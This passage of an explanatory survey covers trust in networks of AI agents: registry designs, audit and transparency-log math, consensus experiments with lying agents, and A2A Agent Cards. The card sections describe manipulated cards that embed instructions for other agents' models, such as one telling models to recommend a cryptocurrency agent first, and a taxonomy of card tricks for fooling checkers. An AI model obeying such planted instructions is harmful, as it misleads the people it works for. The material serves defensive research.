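SAGA-HYB splits the registry into parts called shards, each with its own controller and database. Agents that handle sensitive data go on shards with Byzantine consensus, and most others go on monitored shards. A dishonest shard can harm only the users and agents assigned to it, but agents on monitored shards can still be harmed before the monitor raises an alarm. All requests pass through a router that sends them to the right shard, so a faulty router could block any of them.

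Laws and colleagues tested the designs on one computer with a 16-core processor. Except in one test with more replicas, each database could survive a single fault, which required three replicas with Raft and four with Byzantine consensus. In the speed tests, they replicated only the database, and audits made up 25% of the load. The throughput figures below are for the most common requests, and the times are for setting up one contact between agents in Europe and Asia, with the Provider in the United States.

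| Design | Throughput compared with SAGA | Time to set up a contact |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 100% | 0.32 s |
| SAGA-BFT | about 1% | 2.45 s |
| SAGA-MON | about 95% | under 0.34 s |
| SAGA-AUD | about 85% | under 0.34 s |
| SAGA-HYB, with one Byzantine shard in ten | not given | 0.63 s on average |

The hybrid's average time, about twice SAGA's, is calculated from the other measurements. Agents on its Byzantine shard would still wait about as long as in SAGA-BFT.

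Laws and colleagues attribute SAGA-BFT's low throughput to the overhead of Byzantine consensus, in which every replica exchanges messages with all the others in several rounds. But PBFT's 24 messages are only six times Raft's four, which can't by itself explain a hundredfold difference. The database software also differed, since SAGA used RethinkDB, an ordinary database, and SAGA-BFT used BigchainDB, which is built on a blockchain protocol. Castro and Liskov's replicated file service was only 3% slower than an ordinary unreplicated one. The 1% figure therefore applies to one particular system, and other software might do much better. A complete SAGA-BFT would also have to replicate the controller, though, which would slow it down further.

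Even 2.45 seconds may be acceptable for a single contact, since the language models took 8 to 34 seconds to do their part of the test tasks. The low throughput is a bigger problem for a registry with many users, although longer-lasting tokens would reduce the number of requests.

### How often probes catch a lie

The chance of catching a dishonest Provider by auditing depends on how often it misbehaves. Let α be the share of requests it mishandles, q the chance that a check notices when this happens, and m the number of checks in a round. A single check catches the Provider with probability αq and misses it with probability 1 − αq. If the checks are independent, all m miss it with probability (1 − αq)^m, so the chance of catching it in one round is

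s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m

If the Provider mishandles 30% of requests and every check of a mishandled request detects the problem, a round of four checks has a chance s = 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, of catching the Provider. With a round starting every 15 seconds, the auditor takes an average of 15/0.76, or about 20 seconds, to catch it. After a minute, or 16 checks, the chance of having caught it is 99.7%.

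A Provider that lies only rarely can go undetected much longer. If it mishandles one request in a thousand, each round has a 0.4% chance of catching it, and the average time to detection rises to about an hour. A busy Provider could mishandle many requests in that time.

The formula also assumes that the Provider can't tell an auditor from other users and treats everyone alike. In the tests, Laws and colleagues used a controller that mishandled 30% of requests regardless of who sent them. Monitoring caught every case after a short delay, and auditing caught as many as the formula predicted. But a Provider might have a reason to mistreat only one user. If it ignored only the instructions of Buyer's owner, other people's audits would never detect this. Buyer's owner would have to run the audits, preferably on Buyer's own policy.

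Like the other designs, auditing can't detect leaks, because a Provider that copies private data can still answer every request correctly.

### Transparency logs

An auditor learns only how the Provider treats the auditor, but a transparency log lets users check whether the Provider has given everyone the same record. *AgentHub* (2025), a research agenda for a public registry of agents, includes transparency logs and signed agent descriptions among its basic requirements. It takes both from existing software package registries.

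The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Many companies can issue certificates, and a careless or dishonest one could issue a false certificate for any site. Several independent operators therefore publish logs of the certificates they receive, and major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Let's Encrypt logs the certificates it issues, so Softaculous could have discovered the attacker's certificate in August 2026 by watching for new ones in its name. Logging would not have stopped the attacker from getting or using the certificate.

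A transparency log is append-only, which means that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The operator computes a hash of each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For a log with four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H is the hash function. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

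Suppose the Provider keeps such a log of policy changes, and the block on Finder is entry 3. To prove that the log contains this entry, the Provider gives Buyer's owner h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The owner computes h₃ from the entry, combines it with these two hashes and checks that the result matches the signed root. If the Provider had only pretended to record the block, it couldn't supply this proof, so Buyer's owner would find out immediately. For a log with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

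The Provider could still keep two logs, showing Buyer's owner one that includes the block and everyone else one that doesn't. Each log would pass every check on its own. But the Provider would have signed two different roots for logs with the same number of entries, and anyone holding both signed roots could prove that it had equivocated. Observers therefore have to compare the roots they receive. They could share these roots by gossip using little bandwidth, because a signed root is small however long the log becomes.

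A log of policies also doesn't show whether the Provider follows them. To show that, the Provider would have to log each one-time key it hands out. Buyer could enforce this by refusing any key that came without proof of a log entry, as browsers do with certificates. The owner's software could then search the log for keys that the policy didn't allow. A public log of these keys would reveal who contacts whom, so it would need to hide the names from everyone but the agents' owners.

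A transparency log needs only one operator and no quorum, so it avoids most of the overhead of Byzantine consensus, but it exposes contradictions only after they have happened. If Finder gets an extra key, Buyer's owner can block it again and move to another Provider. But if the Bank agent relied on the same log to decide whether Alice had withdrawn a permission, she might learn of the lie only after her money was gone.

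## Experiments in which language-model agents try to agree

A registry's replicas reach agreement by running a fixed program. Language-model agents could instead talk until they agree, so nobody would have to write a protocol first. Researchers have begun to measure how often this works.

### The number game

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. The agents ran on Qwen3, a family of open models, in versions with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of a model's size). Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one result to another. A round had three steps:

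1. Every agent sends all the others a number and a short explanation.
2. Every agent reads the proposals and votes to stop or to continue.
3. The game ends if at least two thirds of the agents vote to stop. Otherwise a new round begins, up to a limit of 50.

A run counted as valid agreement if all honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it. For example, if the agents started with 5, 12, 30 and 45, agreeing on their average, 23, wouldn't count.

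When no agent lied, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Most failed runs reached the round limit, which in consensus protocols is a failure of termination.

Berdoz and colleagues also told some groups that liars might be present and others that everyone was honest, although neither had any liars. The warning lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, and groups that didn't receive it reached agreement in about half the time. This is a drawback for agents that deal with strangers, because they need the warning.

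The researchers then added one to four liars to eight honest agents running the larger model, and even one liar sharply reduced the success rate. The liars rarely got the group to accept an invalid number, but they often kept it from finishing. The stopping rule made this easier because ending the game with four liars among the twelve agents took eight votes. If all four liars voted to continue, one hesitant honest agent could keep the game going.

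In other ways the test was easy on the honest agents. Berdoz and colleagues tried only one set of instructions for the liars, and a liar had to send everyone the same message, which rules out equivocation. All honest agents therefore received the same list of numbers in every round. If each had announced its starting number and then adopted the lowest number on the list, they would all have agreed after one exchange. A liar could have made the result 0, but it couldn't have prevented agreement. A one-line program could apply this rule, but the agents often failed to agree because they had no common rule.

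### Discarding the highest and lowest numbers

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a filter from older consensus research would help agents agree. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The agents exchanged numbers without explanations, saw only the previous round, and ran for a fixed number of rounds. A run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end, even if none had started with it. Some lying agents pushed towards 50 and others towards 0 to split the group.

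The filter sorts the numbers an agent has received and discards the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the number of liars the group wants to withstand. Suppose seven agents, two of them liars, propose these numbers:

0, 19, 22, 24, 27, 30, 50

With f = 2, the filter discards 0, 19, 30 and 50, which leaves 22, 24 and 27. This removes two honest numbers, 19 and 30, along with the liars' 0 and 50, but every remaining number must lie within the range of the honest ones. If a liar's number survives, the filter has discarded two lower numbers, and the other liar sent at most one of them. At least one honest number is therefore lower, and by the same argument at least one is higher.

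The filter made a large difference when every agent could hear every other. These are the success rates over 10 runs per setting, where temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's output:

| Temperature | Liars | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
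| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Ten runs are too few for precise figures. With two liars and no filter, the success rate in other batches of ten ranged from 20% to 70%, and longer games were no more successful. But the benefit of the filter is too large and consistent to be chance, and it also appeared in a test with 30 runs per setting.

Under the 3f + 1 bound, 15 honest agents can withstand up to seven liars if they follow a suitable protocol. The agents failed with far fewer liars when they didn't use the filter. The filter let them keep succeeding with more than seven because these particular liars always proposed extreme numbers.

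The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas set f to 6 even though there were only four, two or no liars. Every run succeeded, compared with 60% of unfiltered runs without liars. With 15 agents and f = 6, each agent sees at most three numbers, all from the middle of the list, so the program produces most of the agreement and leaves the model little to decide.

Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could evade the filter by staying within the honest range. If the two liars in the example had proposed 23 and 26, the filter would have left 23, 24 and 26, two of them from liars. This does limited harm in the classical protocols, because honest participants move to an average of the remaining numbers. Their range shrinks, which leaves the liars less and less room to evade the filter.

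However, language models don't reliably average. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave eight small models another agent's estimate of how likely a claim was to be true. The models sometimes moved past that estimate and sometimes away from it. An average always lies between the two estimates, so the classical guarantee doesn't apply to a model that receives filtered numbers and then chooses its own.

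Anand and Pappas also tried a network in which agents heard only from their neighbours. If a group of agents in such a network hears from no more than f outsiders, the filter may remove all the outsiders' numbers, and the group never changes its position. The network therefore must not contain two separate groups that are both this isolated, even after up to f agents turn out to be liars. The researchers checked every possible division of their network and found that it met this condition for up to four liars. Within that limit, the agents usually agreed without the filter, and adding it changed little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's many links, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the complete network has even more links and its unfiltered agents did badly.

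### Larger groups and newer models

Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards, so neither experiment establishes what frontier models can do. Tests with larger models give better results, but those results vary greatly with the task and with which agents can talk to each other.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on five coordination tasks in which agents could message only their neighbours. In the simplest task, all agents had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. With 4 to 16 agents, they succeeded between 67% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. This task is easier than choosing among 51 values, and there were no liars among the agents. In a harder task, where neighbours had to join different groups, the best model succeeded 62% of the time.

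When Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents, its success rate fell to nearly zero on all five tasks as the networks grew. The transcripts of the smaller networks suggest some reasons. Some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network.

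Much larger groups can agree if every agent sees everyone's current choice. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents two options with no reason to favour either, and let one agent at a time reconsider. They found that most models followed the majority according to one formula. If m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, an agent picks the first with probability

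P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, so m = 0.2. An agent with β = 0 picks that option half the time, one with β = 1.5 about 65% of the time, and one with β = 3.75 about 82% of the time.

Agents agree quickly if β is greater than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, a threshold of 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, β also falls as the group grows. The group-size limit for quick agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

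Agents that represent different people will often want different results. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, therefore gave 36 agents conflicting payoffs. The group had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group chose its favourite colour, £0.15 if it chose the other, and nothing if the group didn't agree. Six open models succeeded in only 2 of 1,080 games in the settings that Jones and colleagues also used for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol succeeded in 129 of 180:

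| Network | Without messages | With messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents have many links | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Local links plus some long-distance ones | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Nine tight groups of four, joined in a ring | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Sol did well because its agents readily gave up their favourite colour when most of their neighbours had chosen the other. This habit caused the failures in the network of tight groups, where most of an agent's neighbours were in its own group. A red group and a blue group could therefore exist side by side, each following its own majority. Messages helped because Sol's agents used them to describe the network beyond their neighbours.

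Agents that usually agree on one task can fail to agree on another. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, had GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 agents plan staffing over A2A. Each agent held one private fact, and Gao counted a group as agreeing if its estimates for each role differed by at most one worker. In the easier task, 92.9% of groups agreed when they exchanged explanations and 8.8% when they exchanged only numbers. In the harder task, agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that a customer had cancelled another contract. Only 41.7% of groups agreed on this task when they exchanged explanations. Under these conditions, groups running Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on an accurate answer in all 40 of their runs, while groups running GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 of 40. Gao never asked the agents to agree, so some may not have tried to.

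Neither Jones and colleagues nor Gao included liars, but a follow-up by De Marzo's team did. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, a few agents that stubbornly held one opinion could bring a whole group over to it, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed those agents. The liars in the number game mostly prevented agreement, but when agents follow the majority closely, liars can also determine what the group agrees on. Agreeing too easily seems to be a common fault in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,913 records of failed runs in which agents agreed too early without checking the answer, and 834 in which they kept switching between answers.

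### A permission has no middle

Agents that start with the numbers 20 and 30 can compromise on 25. But if East wants to pay Buyer's $150 and West wants to refuse, paying $75 would not be a compromise, because nobody asked for that amount and it would be wrong whether East or West was right.

Agents can still agree when there is no midpoint between the options, as with red and blue. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving meaningless labels to mixed groups of stronger and weaker models. Each model started with its own label, and the groups most often ended up with the strongest model's. When 12 agents running a larger Claude model met 12 running a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. But neither a majority nor a stronger model has any authority over Alice's account, so Buyer should not get its way just because it runs on a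 better model than the Bank agent.

The filter can run on a spending limit, since it is a number, but it could discard the correct value. Suppose seven agents report how much Planner may spend. Six still have Alice's old grant of $500, and Alice's own phone reports $0 because she has just withdrawn it. With f = 1, the filter discards the $0 as an outlier, and all the agents agree on $500. The filter is designed on the assumption that an unusual value is probably false, but a permission depends on what the person entitled to grant it says, however many agents report something else.

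Permissions that consist of several rights create another problem. Suppose three honest administrators each want to open two of a company's three accounts to Finder. One proposes A and B, another A and C, and the last B and C. A protocol that decides on each account separately could open all three, although each administrator wanted to keep one closed. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) notes that deciding a value bit by bit can produce one that no honest participant proposed. It also shows that preventing this requires a better-connected network when there are three or more possible values.

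Text can't be sorted from lowest to highest, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the filter by having each agent score its neighbours' answers and drop those with the lowest scores. The protection then depends on how well the scoring model judges answers, and a dishonest agent that writes persuasively may score well.

### Agreement by program

Agents can use an ordinary consensus program such as Raft or PBFT instead of negotiating an agreement themselves. The language models choose what to propose, and the program settles on one proposal and makes sure that every agent ends up with the same decision.

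A program also makes the decision final. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts language models with Paxos, an older consensus protocol in which a value is permanent once a majority of replicas has accepted it. A majority of language-model agents may hold the same answer in one round and give different answers in the next because they keep revising them.

Reaching agreement through conversation also takes a lot of text. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026) had five agents agree on six numbers describing a software design. With GPT-5.4 Mini, this took 9 to 17 rounds, in which the agents read about 42,000 to 68,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word). By comparison, four PBFT replicas need 24 short messages to settle a command. The agents also needed an explicit instruction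 to compromise in every round. Without it, their disagreement often grew.

A fixed rule can sometimes produce an accurate group decision without a consensus protocol, even when the agents don't agree. Gao took the median of the agents' final estimates as each group's decision. In the harder staffing task with explanations, that decision was accurate in 68.3% of runs, although the agents agreed in only 41.7%. The explanations still helped, because the median was almost never accurate when agents exchanged only numbers.

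Several designs have language models make the judgments and ordinary code check whether they agree. In an example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two language models judge whether a patient has sepsis and exchange their reasons, while ordinary code checks whether their verdicts match and counts the rounds. Two agents rarely phrase a proposal identically, so in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) a program extracts a structured record from each agent's text, with fields such as the verdict and the evidence, and works only with the records. If too few proposals are close enough to one another, the program stops without a decision.

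For Alice's money, the division could look like this:

1. Buyer, a language model, picks a table and fills in a payment request with the shop, the amount and its delegation tokens.
2. Each copy of the Bank agent checks the tokens and limits with ordinary code.
3. A consensus program puts the request in one order with all other payments and withdrawals from Alice's account.
4. The Bank agent pays if no withdrawal comes earlier in that order and the total stays within Alice's limits. If the program can't settle the order, the Bank agent doesn't pay.

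Buyer's arguments in the first step, however clever, cannot affect the other three steps, provided that no language model can override the code that runs them. But like any consensus protocol, the program can still settle on a poor proposal, such as an overpriced table. Asking several agents to choose the table might help, but less if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

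## What Agent Cards claim and what can be checked

Before Buyer hires Finder, it needs some idea of what Finder can do. Under A2A, most of this information comes from an Agent Card that Finder's operator writes. Delegation tokens and consensus determine who may spend Alice's money, so they don't help Buyer judge how well Finder compares prices.

An operator publishes the card as a file at a fixed location on its website, so any agent that knows the website's name can fetch it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets agents get cards from a registry or from their own settings. Version 1.0 of the protocol, which became final in March 2026, defines 14 fields for a card, eight of them compulsory. The main ones in Finder's card might look like this:

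| Field | Content | How Buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Finder, "finds the best price for furniture" | by trying the service |
| Provider | the name and website of Finder's operator | with a signature, if Buyer knows the operator's key |
| Interfaces | the address for requests and the A2A version used there | by connecting |
| Capabilities | sends results as they arrive | by requesting them that way |
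| Skills | "compares live prices from 40 furniture shops", with the tags "furniture" and "prices" and the example "find an oak table under $200" | by comparing its answers with the shops' own prices |

The capabilities field covers only technical features of the connection, and Buyer soon detects if one is missing. Claims about what the agent can do go in the skills field. Google Cloud's programming reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. The protocol doesn't define what any particular skill means, so one operator may use "price comparison" for live prices and another for last week's. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), compares a skill's example requests to advertising copy because other agents read them when choosing an agent.

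Buyer might choose an agent as follows:

1. Its software fetches the cards of several candidates.
2. It gives the text of the cards to Buyer's language model, together with the task.
3. The model picks the agent whose description fits best.
4. The software looks up that agent's address on its card and sends it the task.

Some developers replace the second and third steps with a fixed table of which agent gets which task. If a model chooses instead, a card's author can try to direct Buyer's model by putting instructions in the card, because language models sometimes follow instructions in the material they read. This can happen before Buyer has had any contact with the agent.

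### A valid signature on a false claim

An operator may sign its card, though A2A doesn't require this. It removes the signature field and puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text. It then signs the text and attaches the signature, a label for the key and, optionally, a link to the public key. Buyer puts the card into the same form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

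A forger could copy Finder's card, replace the address for requests with its own, sign the result with its own key and link to that key. The signature would be valid, so Buyer has to get the key from a source it already trusts or check that the link leads to Finder's operator. As Ghumare points out, checking the signature and deciding whether to do business with the key's owner are separate steps.

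Suppose Buyer has the right key, but Finder checks only three shops, all of which pay it a commission. The operator still writes "40 furniture shops" on the card and signs it. The signature is valid, as it would be if the operator corrected the number to three and signed the card again.

### Cards on the public internet

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search for cards at the standard location on 36.1 million internet domains. The search found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains, but would have missed agents that companies list only in private catalogues. A separate count, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), found 65 organisations that published a card, but software that follows the standard could read the cards of only ten.

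Two annotators independently labelled each of the 310 cards benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of them, or 96.8%. But most cards were harmless, so two people who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 83.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining gap the annotators closed:

κ = (0.968 − 0.835) / (1 − 0.835) ≈ 0.80

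All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing them, the annotators classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent, and its description contained an instruction, worded much like ordinary advertising, for other agents' models to recommend that agent first.

The annotators judged only the text and didn't try out any of the agents. They would probably have labeled Finder's card benign, since nothing about "40 furniture shops" looks suspicious.

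Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the ways of manipulating a card into ten kinds, which form three families:

- Some influence the choice of agent. The author of the card gives instructions to the model that reads it, exaggerates the agent's merits, or asks a security checker for a favourable verdict.
- Others misrepresent what the agent does. The author advertises skills that the agent lacks, adds skills that don't fit its stated purpose, or lists skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together.
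- The rest help a card get past a checker. The author disguises text with unusual characters, buries it in irrelevant material, conceals where requests really go, or leaves out details that a checker needs.

### The SECCARD checker

The researchers also built SECCARD, a program that examines a card before an agent acts on it. It has three parts:

1. A format check discards files that lack any of the eight compulsory fields.
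2. A set of fixed rules looks for warning signs, such as superlatives, invisible characters, mentions of sensitive actions, and skills that have little in common with the agent's description. Each sign adds points. A card with fewer than 3 points is benign, one with 3 to 7 is suspicious, and one with 8 or more is malicious.
3. A language model, called the judge, reads the main text fields and picks one of the same three labels. It has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates the judge can produce a wrong label but can't make the judge do anything else.

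The fixed rules don't follow instructions written in a card, but they also can't interpret its meaning. They rated the cryptocurrency card only suspicious, while language-model judges correctly rated it malicious. SECCARD leaves users to decide how to combine the two verdicts.

The published detection rates are for the judges alone. For one test, the researchers took 60 benign cards from their collection and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation. For another, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 manipulated cards from scratch. If a manipulation was meant to be malicious, a judge had to label the card malicious to get credit for catching it. For milder manipulations, "suspicious" was enough. The researchers tried nine judges, including these six:

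| Judge | Altered real cards caught | False alarms on the 60 originals | Synthetic cards caught | False alarms on all 282 benign cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 46.5% |
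| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 14.9% |

The best judge's false-alarm rate of 1.7% represents one false alarm on 60 cards. In the full collection, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its 39 alarms were false. Several other judges did much worse on the full collection than on the 60 originals, even though the researchers had picked those 60 at random from the same benign cards. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8's false-alarm rate rose from 5.0% to 25.9%. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, and the higher figures are the safer estimate of how many honest agents a judge would reject.

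All nine judges received the same synthetic cards and instructions, but the share they caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. The gap was widest for cards whose skills are dangerous only in combination, where GPT-5.5 caught every card and Phi-4 caught only 17%. GPT-5.5 did worst on cards with missing or contradictory details, catching 67% of them. SECCARD relies mainly on its fixed rules to catch those cards, so a user has reason to run both the rules and a judge.

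These tests measure how often judges recognise a manipulated card, but not how often such a card would have misled an agent choosing another agent for a task.

### Two Finders with the same card

A judge that reads only the card can detect a false claim only if something in the text reveals it, such as a skill that clashes with the agent's description. Finder's claim is false but consistent with everything else on its card. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the false skills planted in real cards, but that result doesn't show that it would catch Finder's.

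Suppose an honest Finder checks 40 shops and a dishonest one checks three, but their cards have identical text. SECCARD's rules must give both the same score. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, but it has no reason to trust one card more than the other. Accepting the claim lets the dishonest Finder through, and rejecting it turns the honest one away. A more capable judge would face the same problem, because nothing on the cards distinguishes the two Finders. Nesterenko and Tixeuil used the same kind of argument to prove that honest routers can't tell whether two lying routers share a link.

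A checker can therefore detect faulty formatting, hidden text, instructions aimed at other models, and claims that are inconsistent or wildly implausible. To find out how many shops Finder really checks, Buyer needs evidence from outside the card. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists standard tests, trials in a closed environment, and endorsements from other agents as sources of such evidence.

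### NANDA and claims signed by third parties

A registry could collect this evidence and pass it on. A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to choose a catalogue or build its own. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry called NANDA, with a small index and a longer document for each agent, called AgentFacts. The index holds only a short signed record for each agent, with its identifier and links to its AgentFacts. The AgentFacts contain much the same information as an Agent Card, along with claims about the agent that other parties have signed.

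Suppose a consumer-testing laboratory compares Finder's answers with the prices in 40 shops. It signs a statement, valid for one month, that Finder found the lowest price in 188 of 200 trials. Buyer could use the statement like this:

1. It looks up Finder in the index and checks the signature on the record.
2. It follows the link to Finder's AgentFacts.
3. It checks the laboratory's signature and the expiry date on the statement.
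4. It asks the laboratory whether it has withdrawn the statement.
5. It decides whether it trusts this laboratory to judge price comparisons.

This is better evidence than Finder's card because the laboratory, unlike Finder's operator, doesn't profit when Buyer hires Finder. But its value still depends on the fifth step. In NANDA, companies, industry groups and certification bodies vouch for agents within "trust zones". Each zone has its own rules, and zones can agree to recognise one another's statements. Buyer can keep a list of issuers it accepts or insist on two independent audits. It also needs to check who the issuer is, because the format doesn't require the issuer to be independent, and in the paper's sample document Salesforce certifies its own agent.

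NANDA keeps copies of its records up to date mainly by having them expire. Each record has a time limit for reuse, which is an hour for the sample index record and as little as 30 seconds for addresses that change often. Two clients can hold different versions until their copies expire. The abstract also mentions an update protocol based on conflict-free replicated data types, a family of designs that includes Matrix, but the rest of the paper doesn't describe one.

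Issuers withdraw a claim by adding it to a revocation list, which clients are supposed to query, or by letting it expire. Raskar and colleagues say that revocation takes less than a second, and that claims valid for under five minutes make this possible. But a client that relies on expiry alone could go on accepting a withdrawn claim for nearly five minutes, or the certificate in the sample document for up to a year. To learn of a withdrawal within a second, a client would have to query the issuer's list each time it uses a claim, which requires the issuer to be online.

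Raskar and colleagues leave formal rules for revocation to future work. They designed NANDA for trillions of agents but report no measurements at any scale. Guo and colleagues list NANDA as a proof of concept.

### A root, registries and resolvers

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, borrow the structure of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Their design has three layers:

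- A root keeps the list of registries that others should trust.
- Each registry confirms who controls an agent, issues its certificates and publishes its description. It also adds its own ending to the agent's name, so that anyone can see which registry the agent belongs to.
- Resolvers collect the descriptions from all trusted registries and answer questions such as "which agents compare furniture prices?"

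The root therefore vouches for registries, and registries vouch for the identity of agents. To register Finder, its operator must prove that it controls Finder's domain. Buyer can then choose among three levels of identity check. The basic level uses two certificates, the next adds a transparency log, and the highest also uses signed domain records that tie Finder's key to its domain.

Finder's false claim would pass at all three levels, because they all concern Finder's identity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't guarantee that an agent's description is correct, that its service is good or that it behaves well. They recommend combining it with other safeguards, such as monitoring agents' behavior. NANDA has a place for a laboratory's test results, whereas this design mainly makes it harder for Finder's operator to use a false name.

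Resolvers periodically download the list of trusted registries from the root and the agents' descriptions from the registries. If a registry turns out to be compromised or malicious, the root broadcasts this to the resolvers, and they stop trusting the registry. This also cuts off any honest agents registered there. When a single agent loses its registration, a resolver can't remove it from search results until the resolver next downloads an update from the registry.

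Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it with an agent on Alibaba Cloud's platform. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average and a search took 25, though the slowest 1% of searches took at least 165. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations or 29,000 searches per second, which is fast for a handful of ordinary servers. The researchers have yet to test the design with many registries and resolvers run by different organisations, and they didn't measure how quickly a withdrawal reaches the resolvers.

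### Outdated evidence

Slow updates matter less for capability claims than for permissions. If Buyer hires Finder based on a statement the laboratory withdrew this morning, Buyer may get a poor quote, but the Bank agent still enforces Alice's limits. Registries can therefore let their copies differ for a while and don't need consensus to withdraw a claim.

Even a statement that nobody has withdrawn can be out of date. The operator could switch Finder to a cheaper language model the morning after the laboratory tested it, and the laboratory's signature would remain valid until the statement expired. A shorter lifetime would limit this problem only if the laboratory repeated its 200 trials before each renewal, since signing the old result again would add no evidence.

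## Reputation built from other agents' reports

A laboratory's test of Finder goes out of date, but every job Finder does gives a customer fresh evidence. Planner could ask other agents how Finder's jobs for them turned out. Their answers are trust statements, so they don't have to agree. Planner has to decide how much weight to give each one, because some of the agents may belong to Finder's operator.

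### EigenTrust

One approach is to give the most weight to reports from agents that have good reputations themselves. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) turned this idea into a formula for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers and often received fakes.

Each agent counts its satisfactory dealings with every other agent, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and replaces negative results with 0. It then divides the results by their sum, so that its ratings add up to 1. This stops a liar from giving an accomplice a rating of a million. If cᵢⱼ is the rating that agent i gives agent j, and there are n agents, then agent j's score is

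tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a·pⱼ

The bracket is the sum of the ratings agent j has received, each multiplied by the score of the agent that gave it. The last term is a fixed share for pre-trusted agents, such as those of the network's founders. The designers choose a, which is between 0 and 1, and the values pⱼ, which add up to 1 and are 0 for agents that aren't pre-trusted.

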